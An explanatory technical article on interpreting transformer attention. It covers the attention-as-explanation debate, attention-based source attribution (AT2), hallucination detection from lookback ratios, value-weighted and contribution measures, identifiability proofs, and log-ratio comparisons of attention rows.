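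They first tested whether the tasks required attention. They forced a network to weight all words equally and compared its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, with that of the normal network. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.942 to 0.934 for the baseball and hockey posts. Attention therefore hardly mattered on the posts, the dataset with the lowest correlations, so the weights could explain little about the network's predictions there.

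They then trained complete adversarial models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. To test whether the new weights were a useful guide to the text, they used them in a simple network that processes each word separately and cannot learn its own weights. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

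| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on all four datasets, so they carry information about which words matter. On IMDb, the adversarial model was as accurate as the original, with an F1 score of 0.905, but the simple network scored 0.700 with the adversarial weights, worse than with equal weights. This is probably because a BiLSTM spreads information between words before the attention layer. The vector at "was" can contain information from a nearby word such as "waste", so a model can attend to "was" and still classify the review correctly. The simple network can't do this because it processes each word separately.

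The two sides agreed more about what counts as an explanation than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Jain and Wallace had been asking about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention could still provide plausible explanations, and that the existence of adversarial models should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious.

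### What carries over to language models

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the debate concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas transformers have many. The finding that equal weights do almost as well is unlikely to carry over to transformers, because they move information between words only through attention, while a BiLSTM has another way to do it. Alternative weights were easy to find for one layer and a yes-or-no answer, but that does not establish how easy it would be to find them for hundreds of heads and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Serrano and Smith themselves warned that checking whether the decision changes is too crude a test for language models, where almost anything might change the next word.

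The effect of mixing does carry over to language models, and it probably matters more. Both critical papers found that attention was a much better guide when each vector still represented a single word. In a language model, that is true only at the input to the first layer. By the middle of the network, the vector at a word's position also contains information from earlier positions, so a high weight shows that the head read that position but not which words' information it got there.

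*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested raw attention in two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Huang and Chan used the last layer's attention weights as importance scores and compared them with random scores and several gradient methods on five datasets. One test blanks out tokens at random but tends to keep those with high scores, so the model's predictions should barely change if the scores are good. Another tends to remove the high-scoring tokens, which should disrupt the predictions. Huang and Chan made all methods keep the same expected number of tokens, because otherwise a method with higher scores overall would look better just by keeping more of the text.

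| Average over five datasets (higher is better) | Attention | Random | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping high-scoring tokens, first model | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.505 |
| Keeping high-scoring tokens, second model | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.467 |
| Removing high-scoring tokens, first model | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.919 |
| Removing high-scoring tokens, second model | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.520 |

Attention nearly matched the best method at finding tokens that are enough to preserve a prediction. It was no better than chance at finding tokens whose removal would disrupt the prediction, although in the second model hardly any method was. This may be because attention finds some of the useful tokens but misses others that can stand in for them. An intervention also gives reason for caution, since predictions mostly got no better when *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based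 Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%.

### Attributing an answer to its sources

Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to predict which parts of a prompt a response depends on. They say a response depends on a passage if removing the passage makes the response less probable. They could measure this directly by removing many random sets of passages and rerunning the model each time, but this takes a lot of compute because every new response needs its own runs. Their method, AT2, replaces most of those runs with attention weights that the model has already computed.

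For each head, AT2 adds up the weights on all the tokens of a passage and averages the sum over the tokens of the response. Let $A_{\ell h}(s)$ be this average for passage $s$ and head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The passage's score is a weighted sum over all heads:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ sets how much that head counts toward the scores. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran each one 32 times, hiding each token with probability one half. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the changes in the response's probability as well as possible. This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but it only has to be done once per model.

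AT2 was tested on new responses from Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 400 examples from each of four datasets of news summaries and questions. One test measured how far the response's log-probability fell when the five highest-scoring sources were removed. The other measured how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sources. On both tests, AT2 beat gradients and a plain average of the attention over all heads. It performed about as well as methods that run the model many times for each new response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did quite badly. AT2 also performed well when it was trained on a general collection of instructions instead of examples from the task at hand.

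Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to discard the less important passages before a model answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer needs two passages and most of the others are distractions. This improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention did. Calculating the scores took less than half as long as running the model once.

AT2 and the plain average use the same attention weights. The average is AT2 with all the coefficients equal, which is where the fitting starts, so AT2's entire gain over the average comes from learning how much to count each head.

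Suppose a model has two attention heads and a prompt has two passages, one of which contains the answer. The first head copies facts, and gives the answer passage a weight of 0.30 and the other passage 0.05. The second head mostly attends to whatever came last, and gives the answer passage 0.02 and the other 0.40. The average weights are 0.16 for the answer passage and 0.225 for the other, so a heat map of the averages would highlight the wrong passage. Hiding passages during training would show that the ones the second head attends to most have little effect on the response. If the first head's weights are multiplied by 1 and the second's by 0.1 before adding them, the answer passage scores 0.302 and the other 0.09, which ranks them correctly.

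The fitting also avoids some of the trouble with fixed totals. It compares passages only within one response. If a sink takes 80% of a head's attention in every response, all the other weights are small, and a larger coefficient can make up for it. The coefficient can also make up for a head whose value vectors are short on average. It cannot correct for variation between responses, because each head has the same coefficient everywhere. If a sink takes 40% of the attention in one response and 80% in the next, the head's contribution to the total score falls to a third, even if the head ranks the passages in the same order.

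### Attention on the context as a sign of hallucination

A language model that summarizes an article sometimes adds details that the article does not contain. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that the model then attends less to the article and more to what it has just written. For each head they calculated a lookback ratio from the average weight per context token and the average weight per newly written token:

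$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{context}}}{\bar a_{\text{context}} + \bar a_{\text{new}}}$$

Using averages is a sensible way to guard against dilution, because the ratio stays at one half when all scores are equal, however long the response gets. But averaging does not remove the influence of a sink. Suppose the context has 1,000 tokens including the start marker, and the response so far has 100. The start marker gets 0.80 of the attention, the rest of the context 0.10 and the response 0.10. The ratio is then 0.47, but it would be 0.09 without the start marker. The same head could therefore appear either balanced or to be attending mostly to the response, depending on whether the start marker is counted.

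Chuang and colleagues used the ratios of all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B, an open language model, together to train a logistic regression to tell supported passages from hallucinated ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the labels, which agreed with human judgments in 97% of a sample of 70. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect detector. Some tests used passages with boundaries set in advance so that each was wholly supported or wholly hallucinated, while in others the detector had to judge consecutive stretches of eight tokens.

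| Trained on | Tested on | Text to judge | Lookback ratios | Hidden states (layer 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | Marked passages | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Summaries | Summaries | Marked passages | 88.8 | 83.3 |
| Questions | Summaries | Marked passages | 85.3 | 83.6 |
| Summaries | Questions | Marked passages | 82.0 | 84.7 |
| Questions | Questions | Eight tokens | 87.1 | 97.3 |
| Summaries | Summaries | Eight tokens | 85.3 | 95.2 |
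| Questions | Summaries | Eight tokens | 66.1 | 57.7 |
| Summaries | Questions | Eight tokens | 66.0 | 58.8 |

One ratio per head is therefore about as useful as a full hidden state when the passages are already marked. On short stretches, hidden states do clearly better if the task is familiar, and the ratios do better if it is new. A practical monitor would most often handle short stretches from new tasks, where the ratios' score of 66 is still modest.

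Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to steer the model. At each step they had the model generate eight continuations of eight tokens each and kept the one the detector rated best supported. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, the proportion of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%, nearly matching the 59.0% achieved with a text-checking model trained on about 700 times as much data. This confirms that the signal is useful, but it does not establish that low attention to the article causes hallucinations, because the procedure chooses between finished pieces of text and never changes the attention.

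The signal is also specific to particular heads. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. The ratio for head 13 in layer 30 was close to the maximum in one model and close to zero in the other. This is unsurprising, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and heads with the same number need not do the same job in two models. Even within one family, when Chuang and colleagues mapped the heads of Llama-2-13B onto those of the 7B model, a detector trained on the 7B model scored 73.5 and 78.2 on marked passages from new tasks, compared with 84.0 and 84.3 for one trained on the 13B model.

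Bar-Shalom and colleagues then built a detector that doesn't depend on how the heads in a layer are numbered. They trained it on some models and applied it to others without new labels. Across 16 models and six datasets, it detected hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content) better than all the alternatives they tried, by up to 14 points. The detector also uses token probabilities, so not all of its success is due to attention. Still, the result suggests that models share some attention patterns that comparing individual heads directly would miss.

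### Do vision-language models neglect images?

*See What You Are Told* (2025) cites reports that vision-language models often give images too little attention compared with text. Many people infer that the models neglect the images and answer from the text. They assume that the share of attention an input gets measures how much the model uses it, without a fitted coefficient or a test of effects to support this.

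The image's share depends heavily on a token unrelated to the image. Suppose the image gets 15% of the attention in each of two models. If the main text sink takes 40% in the first, the low end of the range Zhang and colleagues measured, the image gets a quarter of the remaining attention. If the sink takes 65% in the second, the high end, the image gets 43% of the remainder. Someone who counts the sink as text could call both models inattentive to the image, although the second divides its remaining attention almost evenly between image and text.

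Part of the image's share of attention is also misleading. *See What You Are Told* found that some image tokens receive high attention whatever the text is about, much as the start marker does. Removing these visual sinks made no significant difference to response quality. So a model could get less from a large image share than another gets from a small share concentrated on the few patches relevant to the question. *See What You Are Told* proposes moving the surplus attention from sinks to the rest of the image. That remedy assumes that the image's low total share is a problem, even though the same work shows that a high weight on an image token need not matter.

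A change in the image's share of attention may mean little. In one example from *VisiPruner* (2025), the visual sinks held 0.053 of the attention. After they were removed, the weight on the text sinks in the system prompt rose by 0.051. A plot of image against text would show attention shifting from the picture to the words, when about 95% of it had moved from one set of sinks to another. *VisiPruner* also finds that the visual sinks have unusually small value vectors, so they would have added little to the output.

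The image's share of attention may also fall in later layers while the model is still using the image. Early layers may copy information from the image into the vectors of the question's words, and later heads can then use that information by attending to those words. This explanation would fit the shift from image to text that *Look on Demand* found across layers, but the shift alone cannot confirm it.

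Vision-language models may well neglect images in some tasks, but the way to test this is to change the image and see whether the answer changes, as Lin and colleagues did with their driving models.

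## The case for weighting attention by the value vectors

A large attention weight on a very short projected value vector adds almost nothing to a head's output. Many researchers therefore combine the weight with the vector to measure how much each token contributes to the output, rather than how much attention it receives. In BERT, this removes much of the apparent focus on special tokens, and in Llama models it greatly reduces the first token's apparent share. The combined measure does not show whether later layers use the head's output.

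### Special tokens in BERT

The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply the weight by the length of the vector. The length, or norm, of $u_j$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because attention weights are positive,

$$\|a_{ij}\,u_j\| = a_{ij}\,\|u_j\|$$

In the "Paris is" example, this gives 0.08 for the start marker and 0.60 for "Paris".

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues introduced this method, norm-based analysis, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) and used it to explain a puzzle about BERT. BERT reads two passages at a time, with a separator token after each. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT's heads give the separator very high weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. They suggested that attending to the separator lets a head do nothing when the text contains nothing relevant to its function. This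 explanation also requires the separator's vector to be short, which the weights alone cannot show.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran the 144 heads of BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and averaged both measures for each kind of token. The separator, the classification token, commas and periods had high average weights, as Clark and colleagues had reported, but their contributions were generally small once each weight was multiplied by the length of its vector. The table shows why by giving the rank correlation between weight and vector length, which is −1 when the two have opposite orders and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

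| Kind of token | Correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

The separator's vector tends to be shortest where its weight is highest, so the two largely cancel, which supports the idea that attention to the separator does very little. For ordinary tokens, length and weight are almost unrelated, so correcting for length has no consistent effect on high weights. The correction is also often small. In an average head, the standard deviation of vector lengths was 22% of the mean, whereas weights in a single row can easily differ by a factor of ten. A heat map of ordinary words should therefore look broadly similar by either measure in many heads, but not all. In the head with the most variation, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

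Vector length also depends on how common a word is. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent, rank correlated at 0.75 with average vector length but only 0.06 with average weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Common words therefore contribute less in BERT mainly because their vectors are shorter. An attention map does not show vector length, so it probably overstates the contribution of words such as "the" and "of".

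Attention weights can also understate a token's contribution, because a token with a small weight may have a very long value vector. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found many such tokens in GPT-2. They point out that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 gives 2.0, twice what a vector of length 1 gives with all the attention. They also trained a version of GPT-2 that rescales every value vector to length 1, and its training performance was virtually identical to that of an ordinary version. Differences in length are therefore not essential to this kind of model, and removing them would make its weights easier to interpret. However, the output matrix is applied after the rescaling and can still stretch some vectors more than others.

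### A test with known word pairs

Translation can be used to compare the two measures against correct answers. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English. Its heads attend to the German words as it writes each English word, and a good measure of focus might be expected to pick out the German word with the same meaning. The researchers compared the word pairs from each measure with sentences aligned by hand, using the alignment error rate, which is 0 for a perfect match and 100 for a complete failure.

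The paper tests two ways of pairing the words. At each step the model reads the English word it has just written and predicts the next one, so attention at that step could correspond to either word.

| Error rate (average of five training runs) | Matched to the next English word | Matched to the word just written |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Weights and vectors, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
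| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weights and vectors, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |

Including the vectors lowered the error rate in every comparison. In the most successful one, the rate fell by 4.8 points to 25.0, which is better than the established word-alignment program fast_align (28.4) but worse than another, GIZA++ (21.0). Part of the gain came from the German end-of-sentence marker, which had large weights but short vectors. Choosing the right English word lowered the error rate much more, by about 17 points in the best layer with either measure.

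A user without hand-aligned sentences would not know which layer is most accurate, but could choose the one with the largest average contribution. When attention was matched to the word just written, this rule selected the most accurate layer, with an error rate of 25.0. When attention was matched to the next word, it selected a layer with an error rate of 83.0. A layer can therefore contribute a lot without its attention having the meaning a researcher expects. The test also measures agreement with human judgments about translation, so it is evidence of plausibility, in Wiegreffe and Pinter's sense, more than of faithfulness.

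### When different weights give the same output

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose projected value vectors are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1.0, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Later layers receive only the output, so switching between these two sets of weights doesn't affect them.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is possible whenever a text is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if only one set of weights could have produced the head's output from the same vectors. Their proof starts from the size of a head's value vectors, $d_v$, which is 64 in BERT. Multiplying by the output matrix cannot add dimensions, so the projected value vectors of all $n$ tokens lie in a space of at most $d_v$ dimensions. If $n$ is greater than $d_v$, some of the vectors must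 be combinations of others. There are then adjustments $\delta_j$, not all zero, for which

$$\sum_j \delta_j\,u_j = 0$$

and adding them to the weights leaves the output unchanged.

The new weights must still sum to one, so the adjustments must sum to zero, which removes one more dimension. At least $n - d_v - 1$ independent adjustments remain, or 63 for a text of 128 tokens in BERT. The new weights must also be positive, and they will be if the adjustment is small enough, because softmax weights are always greater than zero. In the example with three tokens, the only available adjustment is to add equal amounts to the first and third weights and subtract twice that amount from the second. If nearly all the attention in a row is on one token, the other weights are so close to zero that many adjustments must be tiny.

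Multiplying by the value vectors does not solve this problem. In the example, the products are 0, 0.6 and 0.4 for the first set of weights, and 0, 0.2 and 0.8 for the second. The token that appears to contribute most changes from the second to the third, although the output is the same.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of each attention row that doesn't affect the output. They compute this part by projecting the row onto the set of all adjustments that leave the output unchanged, and they call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. It removes the peak on the separator in the middle layers and a peak on punctuation in the last few layers. This agrees with the norm-based result, although the method is different.

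Effective attention has its own drawbacks. Its values can be negative and need not sum to one. Kobayashi and colleagues object that its usefulness depends on the length of the text, and that it accounts only for whether a weight cancels out, not for the size of the vector. In a short text, a separator token would keep all of its attention even if its vector were extremely small.

The proof also has a gap, which Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) identified in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. An alternative set of weights matters only if the head could have produced it, and the head has to calculate its weights from queries and keys. Each query and key has $d_k$ entries, which is also 64 in a standard head. The table of scores for every pair of tokens in a text therefore has a rank of at most $d_k$, so every row is a combination of the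 same 64 or fewer basic rows. The logarithms of the alternative weights would have to fit the same restriction, though a different constant could first be added to each row.

To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a classifier with one transformer layer on IMDb film reviews. They took a set of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, generated 1,000 alternative sets of weights that left a head's output unchanged. The head could not have produced any of these alternatives, because they all required scores whose rank was too high. But the researchers generated the alternatives at random, and a random table almost never has a low rank, so the test would probably have had the same result even if the head could have produced many other alternatives. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, but still not reliably unique.

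They also suggest making the weights more identifiable by using shorter keys, which restrict the possible scores further. On the film reviews, a standard model was more accurate with keys of one entry (88.4%) than with 64 (80.3%), although such a simple task may not need longer keys. Another way is to use longer value vectors. With 512 entries, the weights were unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. This would be impractical for current language models, since a context of 100,000 tokens would need value vectors of roughly that length in every head.

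A recorded attention row accurately shows the weights the head calculated, but two rows can look very different even when the head's output is the same. Before interpreting a shift in attention between two prompts, a researcher can check whether the output shifted too.

### Contribution weights

Norm-based analysis multiplies each attention weight by the length of the projected value vector, which leaves out the vector's direction. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and projected value vectors of (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (0, 1). The first two contributions cancel, so the output is (0, 0.2). Multiplying weight by length gives 4, 4 and 0.2, so norm-based analysis would rank the third token last, even though the whole output comes from it.

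Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account by measuring how much of each token's vector points the same way as the head's output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij}u_j)}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\|u_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \times \cos(o_i, u_j)$$

The right-hand side factors a contribution weight into the attention weight, the length of the token's vector relative to the output's, and the alignment of the two vectors. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed, so a contribution weight can be negative. The contribution weights in a row still sum to one, as attention weights do. In the example of the cancelling vectors, they are 0, 0 and 1.

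For "Paris is", the output is (0.18, 0.60), and its squared length is 0.3924. The dot product of the output with the weighted vector of "Paris" is 0.36, so the contribution weight of "Paris" is 0.36/0.3924, or 0.917.

| Token | Attention weight | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.037 |
| Paris | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.917 |
| is | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.046 |

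The same formula works for a whole layer if $o_i$ is the combined output of all its heads. Cunningham and Cirone used this version to find which factors account for the variation in contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled five million contribution weights from educational web text and predicted them from one factor or the product of two. The table gives the share of variance each prediction explained.

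| Predictor | First token | Later tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 | 0.055 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Alignment | 0.518 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Weight × length | 0.157 | 0.579 | 0.489 |
| Weight × alignment | 0.611 | 0.834 | 0.305 |
| Length × alignment | 0.725 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

For later tokens, attention is the best single predictor, but it explains only 0.449 of the variance. Adding alignment raises this to 0.834, while adding length raises it only to 0.579. Norm-based analysis therefore leaves out alignment, the more important correction for these tokens. For the first token, the usual sink, the attention weight explains hardly any of the variance, while length and alignment together explain 0.725. Including the first token with the others lowers the figure for attention to 0.055. Results on a set of school mathematics problems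 were very similar.

The product of all three factors explains all of the variance by definition, so the table shows how much information is lost by leaving a factor out, assuming that contribution weights are the right thing to measure. That assumption needs separate evidence, such as Cunningham and Cirone's finding that contribution weights predicted the damage from removing tokens better than attention weights or norms did.

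The three factors vary fairly independently. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between attention and relative length was −0.29, so tokens with more attention tended to have shorter vectors, as the special tokens do in BERT. The correlation between attention and alignment was 0.15. The average cosine between a token's vector and the output was about 0.01, so vectors were about as likely to oppose the output as to reinforce it. The first token's vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, which suggests that it partly cancels them.

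In a Llama model with about one billion parameters, the first token received 63% of the attention on average but supplied 24% of the layer's output. For the 8B model, Cunningham and Cirone report 71% and 14%. They give the same figures for a 3B model, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.

Contribution weights can also change whether a head's focus looks sharp or diffuse. In the 8B model, average attention entropy was 1.21, equivalent to an even spread over about three tokens. The entropy of the contribution weights, after ignoring their signs and rescaling them to sum to one, was 1.79, or about six tokens. Without the first token, which is the attention sink, attention looks more diffuse than contributions, with an entropy of 2.61 (about 14 tokens) compared with 2.27 (about ten).

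A token with a contribution weight of zero can still be important. In the example of the cancelling vectors, the first two tokens have contribution weights of zero only because their vectors oppose each other. Replacing the first token's vector with zeros would change the output from (0, 0.2) to (−4, 0.2), making it about 20 times as long. Contribution weights describe the output the head produced, which can be a poor guide to what it would produce after such a change.

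### Two scores for each token

Norms and contribution weights both separate how strongly a head selects a token from what that token supplies. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar separation to a whole model. Popular explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP give each word a single score, and people usually read the scores as amounts that add up to the model's output. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer cannot work this way because its attention weights sum to one.

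An attention head takes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector however many there are. If a classifier receives the word "perfect" once, twice or three times, the head's output is therefore the same each time, and so is everything computed from it. If the words' scores added up instead, each repetition would make a positive verdict more likely by the same amount. The argument extends to any number of layers, but it assumes that the model has no information about word positions. Real transformers do have this information and could in principle use it to count the repetitions, though Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for every possible text.

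They tested this with standard models that include position information. They made up texts from ten words, gave each word a fixed weight, and chose the labels so that the log-odds of a positive label (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of a negative label) equalled the sum of the weights. They then trained BERT, a smaller version of BERT, and GPT-2 on these texts. Each repetition of "perfect" raised the correct log-odds by 1.5, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. An ordinary network without attention came close to the correct values.

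Their alternative, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), is a surrogate, a simple model that someone fits to the inputs and outputs of a complicated one in order to explain it. It gives each token $t$ a value $v(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$, and predicts the log-odds as a weighted average:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

In SLALOM, a token's value is the log-odds it would produce by itself, and its importance determines how much it counts alongside other tokens. As with attention scores, adding the same constant to every importance doesn't change the output, so SLALOM requires the importances to sum to a fixed constant.

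For example, suppose "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, while "terrible" has a value of −3 and an importance of 2. By itself, "the" gives log-odds of 1. When the two words appear together, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, which gives log-odds of −2.5. Adding "terrible" to "the" therefore lowers the log-odds by 3.5, but "terrible" alone gives −3, so no single score for "terrible" would be right in both cases. Leemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real film review, where "the" had a positive value but such a low importance that other words easily outweighed it.

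The two scores appear to measure different things. Values had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with word scores from a simple classifier that counts words, compared with 0.34 for importances. There is weaker evidence that importances are closer to what people notice. In restaurant reviews, importances were only slightly better than values at predicting which words readers highlighted (0.724 against 0.716, where 0.5 is chance), and for a larger language model, values did better.

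SLALOM makes a definite prediction for any change to the text, and it predicted the effect of deleting words much more accurately than its competitors. But its importances come from fitting the model's outputs, so they are not attention weights and need not match what any head does. SLALOM also gives each token the same value and importance everywhere in the texts it is fitted to, so it cannot represent the way "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

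### What these measures leave out

Norms, effective attention and contribution weights describe a single head or layer. They are difficult to compare across layers because layers differ in how much they add. A token with a contribution weight of 0.5 supplies 0.5 units in a layer whose output has length 1, but a weight of 0.1 supplies a full unit in a layer whose output has length 10. Later layers can also have much less influence than earlier ones. When Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens across all layers instead of within each layer, their results became less stable, especially in two of their four models.

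Weighting by value vectors also does not show which words the information supplied by a position came from. Brunner and colleagues traced the vectors inside BERT back to the input and found that the original token was usually still the largest contributor to the vector at its position, but that its share fell steadily with depth.

Later layers may also discard what a head adds, because their matrices can map some directions to zero. Suppose the layers after the head in the "Paris is" example use only the second entry of its output. The word "is" contributes more than the start marker by every measure in the table except attention, but its vector has a zero in the second entry, so it would not affect the answer. A later layer could also cancel what the head adds by adding an equal and opposite vector. Neither possibility can be detected from the original head's weights and vectors. Leemann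 and colleagues similarly criticize norm-based methods for not explicitly predicting how the model's output will change when someone alters the input.

Even within a single head, a token with a short vector can have a large effect by taking weight from others. For a small change in the attention score of token $j$, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(u_j - o_i)$$

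How much the output changes when a token's score rises depends on the difference between the token's vector and the current output, and a very short vector can be far from the output. In the "Paris is" example, the length of this change per unit of score is 0.48 for the start marker, 0.51 for "Paris" and 0.10 for "is". The start marker supplies less than 4% of the output, yet raising its score changes the output almost as much as raising the score of "Paris" does, because it reduces the attention on "Paris".

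## The case for comparing attention by log-ratios

Researchers who compare two attention rows have to decide whether to include the sink token, and their choice can reverse the result. Log-ratios reduce this problem because the ratio between two other tokens' weights is the same with or without the sink. They also let researchers separate a difference in how much attention the sink receives from a difference in how the rest is spread over the other tokens. Their main weakness is that a change in a tiny weight can count as a large difference even when it barely affects the head's output.

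### Ratios in place of shares

As the fatty acid data showed, a correlation between two shares can change sign when someone removes another part and rescales the rest. Aitchison proposed analyzing the ratios between parts instead, because removing one part leaves the ratios among the others unchanged.

Taking the logarithm puts a ratio and its inverse on an equal footing, so that twice as much is 0.69 and half as much is −0.69. A row of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, but a much smaller set of log-ratios carries the same information. The additive log-ratio (ALR) divides every part by one chosen reference part. When Aitchison presented it in 1982, several discussants objected that it treats the reference differently from the other parts, according to Coenders, Egozcue and colleagues (2023), in *40 years after Aitchison’s article “The statistical analysis of compositional data”*. Aitchison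 responded with the centred log-ratio (CLR), which divides each part by the geometric mean of all $D$ parts:

$$\mathrm{clr}(a)_j = \log\frac{a_j}{g(a)}, \qquad g(a) = (a_1 a_2 \cdots a_D)^{1/D}$$

Other statisticians added isometric log-ratios (ILR) in 2003. Each ILR compares the geometric means of two groups of parts, and $D-1$ of them describe a whole composition of $D$ parts. The table shows all three kinds of log-ratio for the "Paris is" row, where the weights are 0.80 for the start marker, 0.15 for "Paris" and 0.05 for "is".

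| Transform | Values | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ALR | −1.67, −2.77 | "Paris" and "is", each with the start marker |
| CLR | 1.48, −0.19, −1.29 | Each token with the geometric mean of all three |
| ILR | 1.82, 0.78 | The start marker with the other two tokens, then "Paris" with "is" |

None of these is ideal for reading one token at a time. With the start marker as the reference, every ALR value falls when the start marker's score rises, which brings back the correlations that Pearson found between ratios with a common divisor. A CLR value depends on every token in the row, so dropping the start marker changes the value for "Paris" from −0.19 to 0.55, although the gap between "Paris" and "is" stays at 1.10. ILR values are hard to interpret when the groups are large. Aitchison thought that relying on them for practical problems was "fraught with difficulties".

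For groups of tokens, such as an image and a question, the logarithm of the ratio between their summed attention weights is easier to understand. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues, 2022) defends this measure against statisticians who prefer geometric means. It also suits attention because a head adds up its tokens' contributions. In the earlier example, where the image receives 15% of the attention in both vision-language models, the ratio of image to text, excluding the sink, is 0.33 in one model and 0.75 in the other.

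The Aitchison distance compares two whole compositions. It is the ordinary straight-line distance between their CLR values, and it depends only on how the ratios between pairs of parts differ:

$$d_A(p,q)^2 = \sum_j \big(\mathrm{clr}(p)_j - \mathrm{clr}(q)_j\big)^2 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j<k}\left(\log\frac{p_j}{p_k} - \log\frac{q_j}{q_k}\right)^2$$

ILR values give the same distance. The distance is zero only if every pair of parts has the same ratio in both compositions.

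### The same information as the attention scores

For attention, the CLR has a simple meaning. The logarithm of a weight is the token's score minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and the denominator is the same for every token in the row. Subtracting the average logarithm removes it, as Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, shows:

$$\mathrm{clr}(a_i)_j = s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i$$

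Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the average score in the row. The scores in the "Paris is" example are 2.77, 1.10 and 0, and subtracting their average, 1.29, gives the CLR values in the table. Comparing rows by log-ratios therefore means comparing their scores after subtracting each row's average, which doesn't change the softmax output.

Lee plotted these centred scores for one head of Llama-3.2-1B as it read 256 tokens of Dickens. The first token averaged about 6.1, and the query's own token averaged about 1.5. The gap of 4.6 means the first token typically had about 100 times the weight of the query's own token. The sink appears in the plot as a band of high values running through every row.

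The link to scores gives the Aitchison distance two useful properties. First, a bias common to both rows cancels. If a bias adds 3 to the first token's score in each of two heads, their CLR values change by the same amounts and the distance between them stays the same. Cosine similarity would usually change, because both rows would put more weight on the same token. Second, dividing all scores by a temperature of 2 halves every distance, so the same heads remain closest to each other. This holds only if all the heads have the same temperature.

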